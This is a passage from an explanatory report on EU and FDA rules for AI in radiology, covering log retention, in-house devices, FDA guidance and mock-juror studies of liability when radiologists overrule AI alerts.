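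Article 26 also requires hospitals to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is short for an audit of tumour growth, because the hospital in the liver tumour example could delete the log of the March measurement just when the September scan makes it relevant. The log may not contain the mask, so a department that wants to audit volumes should keep both the log and the mask for as long as it keeps the images.

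Clinicians carry out the oversight, but the Act makes the "deployer" responsible for organising it. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the AI under its own authority. For most radiologists, that is the hospital. A radiologist who runs a private practice could be the deployer and have these duties personally.

### AI that a hospital makes for itself

Under Article 5(5) of the EU Medical Devices Regulation, a hospital can develop its own AI and use it on its own patients without meeting all the rules for a commercial product. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2023-1* (2023) explains that the device must stay within one health institution established in the EU, such as a hospital, laboratory or public health institute.

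The hospital has to meet the regulation's general requirements for safety and performance. It must make and use the device under a suitable quality management system, and it can't transfer the device to another legal entity. It must also document why no equivalent device on the market could meet its patients' needs, and review its clinical experience with the device. The hospital is both maker and user, so its own staff have to find and correct any faults. The exemption doesn't add separate duties for individual clinicians.

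The exemption also affects how the AI Act applies. Under the 2025 guidance, in-house devices don't meet the Act's conditions for high-risk AI because no outside body has to assess them, so Articles 14 and 26 would not apply. A hospital that designs its own tumour-volume software would have no duty under the Act to keep logs or guard against automation bias, even though its software has probably been tested by fewer outsiders than a commercial product has.

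The rules may change again before 2028. Under the July amendment, the European Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already protects people equally well. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal that would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

### What the FDA recommends

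In the United States, the FDA's guidance mainly covers what makers should include when they apply to sell a device. Its recommendations are not binding, but makers who take a different approach must still satisfy the law.

The FDA's 2022 guidance on quantitative imaging covers software that produces measurements, such as volumes, from images. It recommends that makers explain how the software obtains a measurement and test its bias and precision under realistic conditions. It also recommends that they tell users how uncertain the measurement is and what kind of images the software needs. For the liver tumour, this would help a radiologist judge whether 7% growth is more than measurement error.

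In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers the whole life of the product. It recommends that makers describe the data they used to develop and test the model, explain its limits to users and plan how to monitor its performance after sale. The FDA also lets makers seek approval in advance for specified future changes to a model, so an authorised product can change without a new application. This gives hospitals more reason to record the software version with each result.

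None of this guidance covers how a radiologist should check a contour, because the FDA regulates devices rather than the practice of medicine. Separate federal rules require hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. But if a wrong volume delays treatment by two months, hospital staff may never recognize that as a device injury.

### Who is responsible?

A radiologist who signs a report containing a wrong AI-measured volume is the most obvious person to blame. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, says that traditional legal doctrine holds clinicians liable, but that liability is unclear when clinicians and software share a decision. Gitau likewise argues that the AI Act requires monitoring and traceability but doesn't settle how to divide responsibility.

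Radiologists also disagree about who should take legal responsibility for a harmful AI result. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to take it, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

A good record could help a court divide responsibility more fairly, because the reported number alone would not show how the error arose or how it was accepted. If the contour was correct but the software used the wrong voxel spacing, the maker would seem more at fault than the radiologist. If the contour plainly included a vessel and the radiologist accepted it within seconds, the radiologist might bear more of the responsibility. The hospital could share responsibility if it gave the radiologist too little time to check or ignored earlier reports of the same error.

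### How mock jurors judged radiologists

Researchers have begun to test how juries might judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. Participants were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said that missing an abnormality AI had found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without any AI.

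In March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues reported a second experiment, with 282 mock jurors, in *Nature Health*. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the jurors judged a hypothetical malpractice case in which AI had correctly flagged an abnormality but the radiologist rejected the alert. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with it.

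Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of duty, meaning care below the standard the law expects, when the radiologist had read the images once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read them twice. If half the jurors judged each version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 11 to 33 percentage points. The second reading therefore probably did reduce findings of breach, although more than half of the jurors still found one.

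AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a second reading as deliberate and see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. Passive deference doesn't fit this case well, since the radiologist had overruled the AI. A simpler explanation is that two readings made the rejection look more careful. It wasn't necessarily more accurate, and the evidence that reading first without AI improves accuracy is mixed.

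These results could push radiologists towards agreeing with the AI. Suppose software flags 100 scans and only ten show real disease. A radiologist who judges each alert independently may reject 85 correctly and one wrongly, and the AI's correct alert for that patient will be on record. A radiologist who accepts all 100 avoids this risk, but 90 patients may have unnecessary follow-up. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study described this kind of legal pressure.

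The same pressure could distort a department's audit. If radiologists fear that a rejected alert will be used as evidence against them, they may reject fewer alerts, and the software will appear to make fewer mistakes.

Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong may reduce the pressure. In the earlier experiment, participants who were given the AI's error rates judged radiologists who had disagreed with it less harshly, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. A department that audits its software would have its own error rates to present. Jurors who know that nine in ten alerts are false may more easily understand why a careful radiologist rejected a correct one.

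Mock verdicts don't bind any court, and people judging a hypothetical case don't face the competing expert witnesses and long deliberation of a real trial. Even a real jury's verdict decides only that case, since case law comes from judges' rulings. To win, a patient must also show that the breach caused harm. Most malpractice suits against radiologists never reach trial, according to AuntMinnie, and most European countries decide such claims without a jury.

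AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI itself misses the abnormality. Both experiments were about missed abnormalities, so they also do not show how jurors would judge a radiologist who accepted a tumour volume 20% too large.
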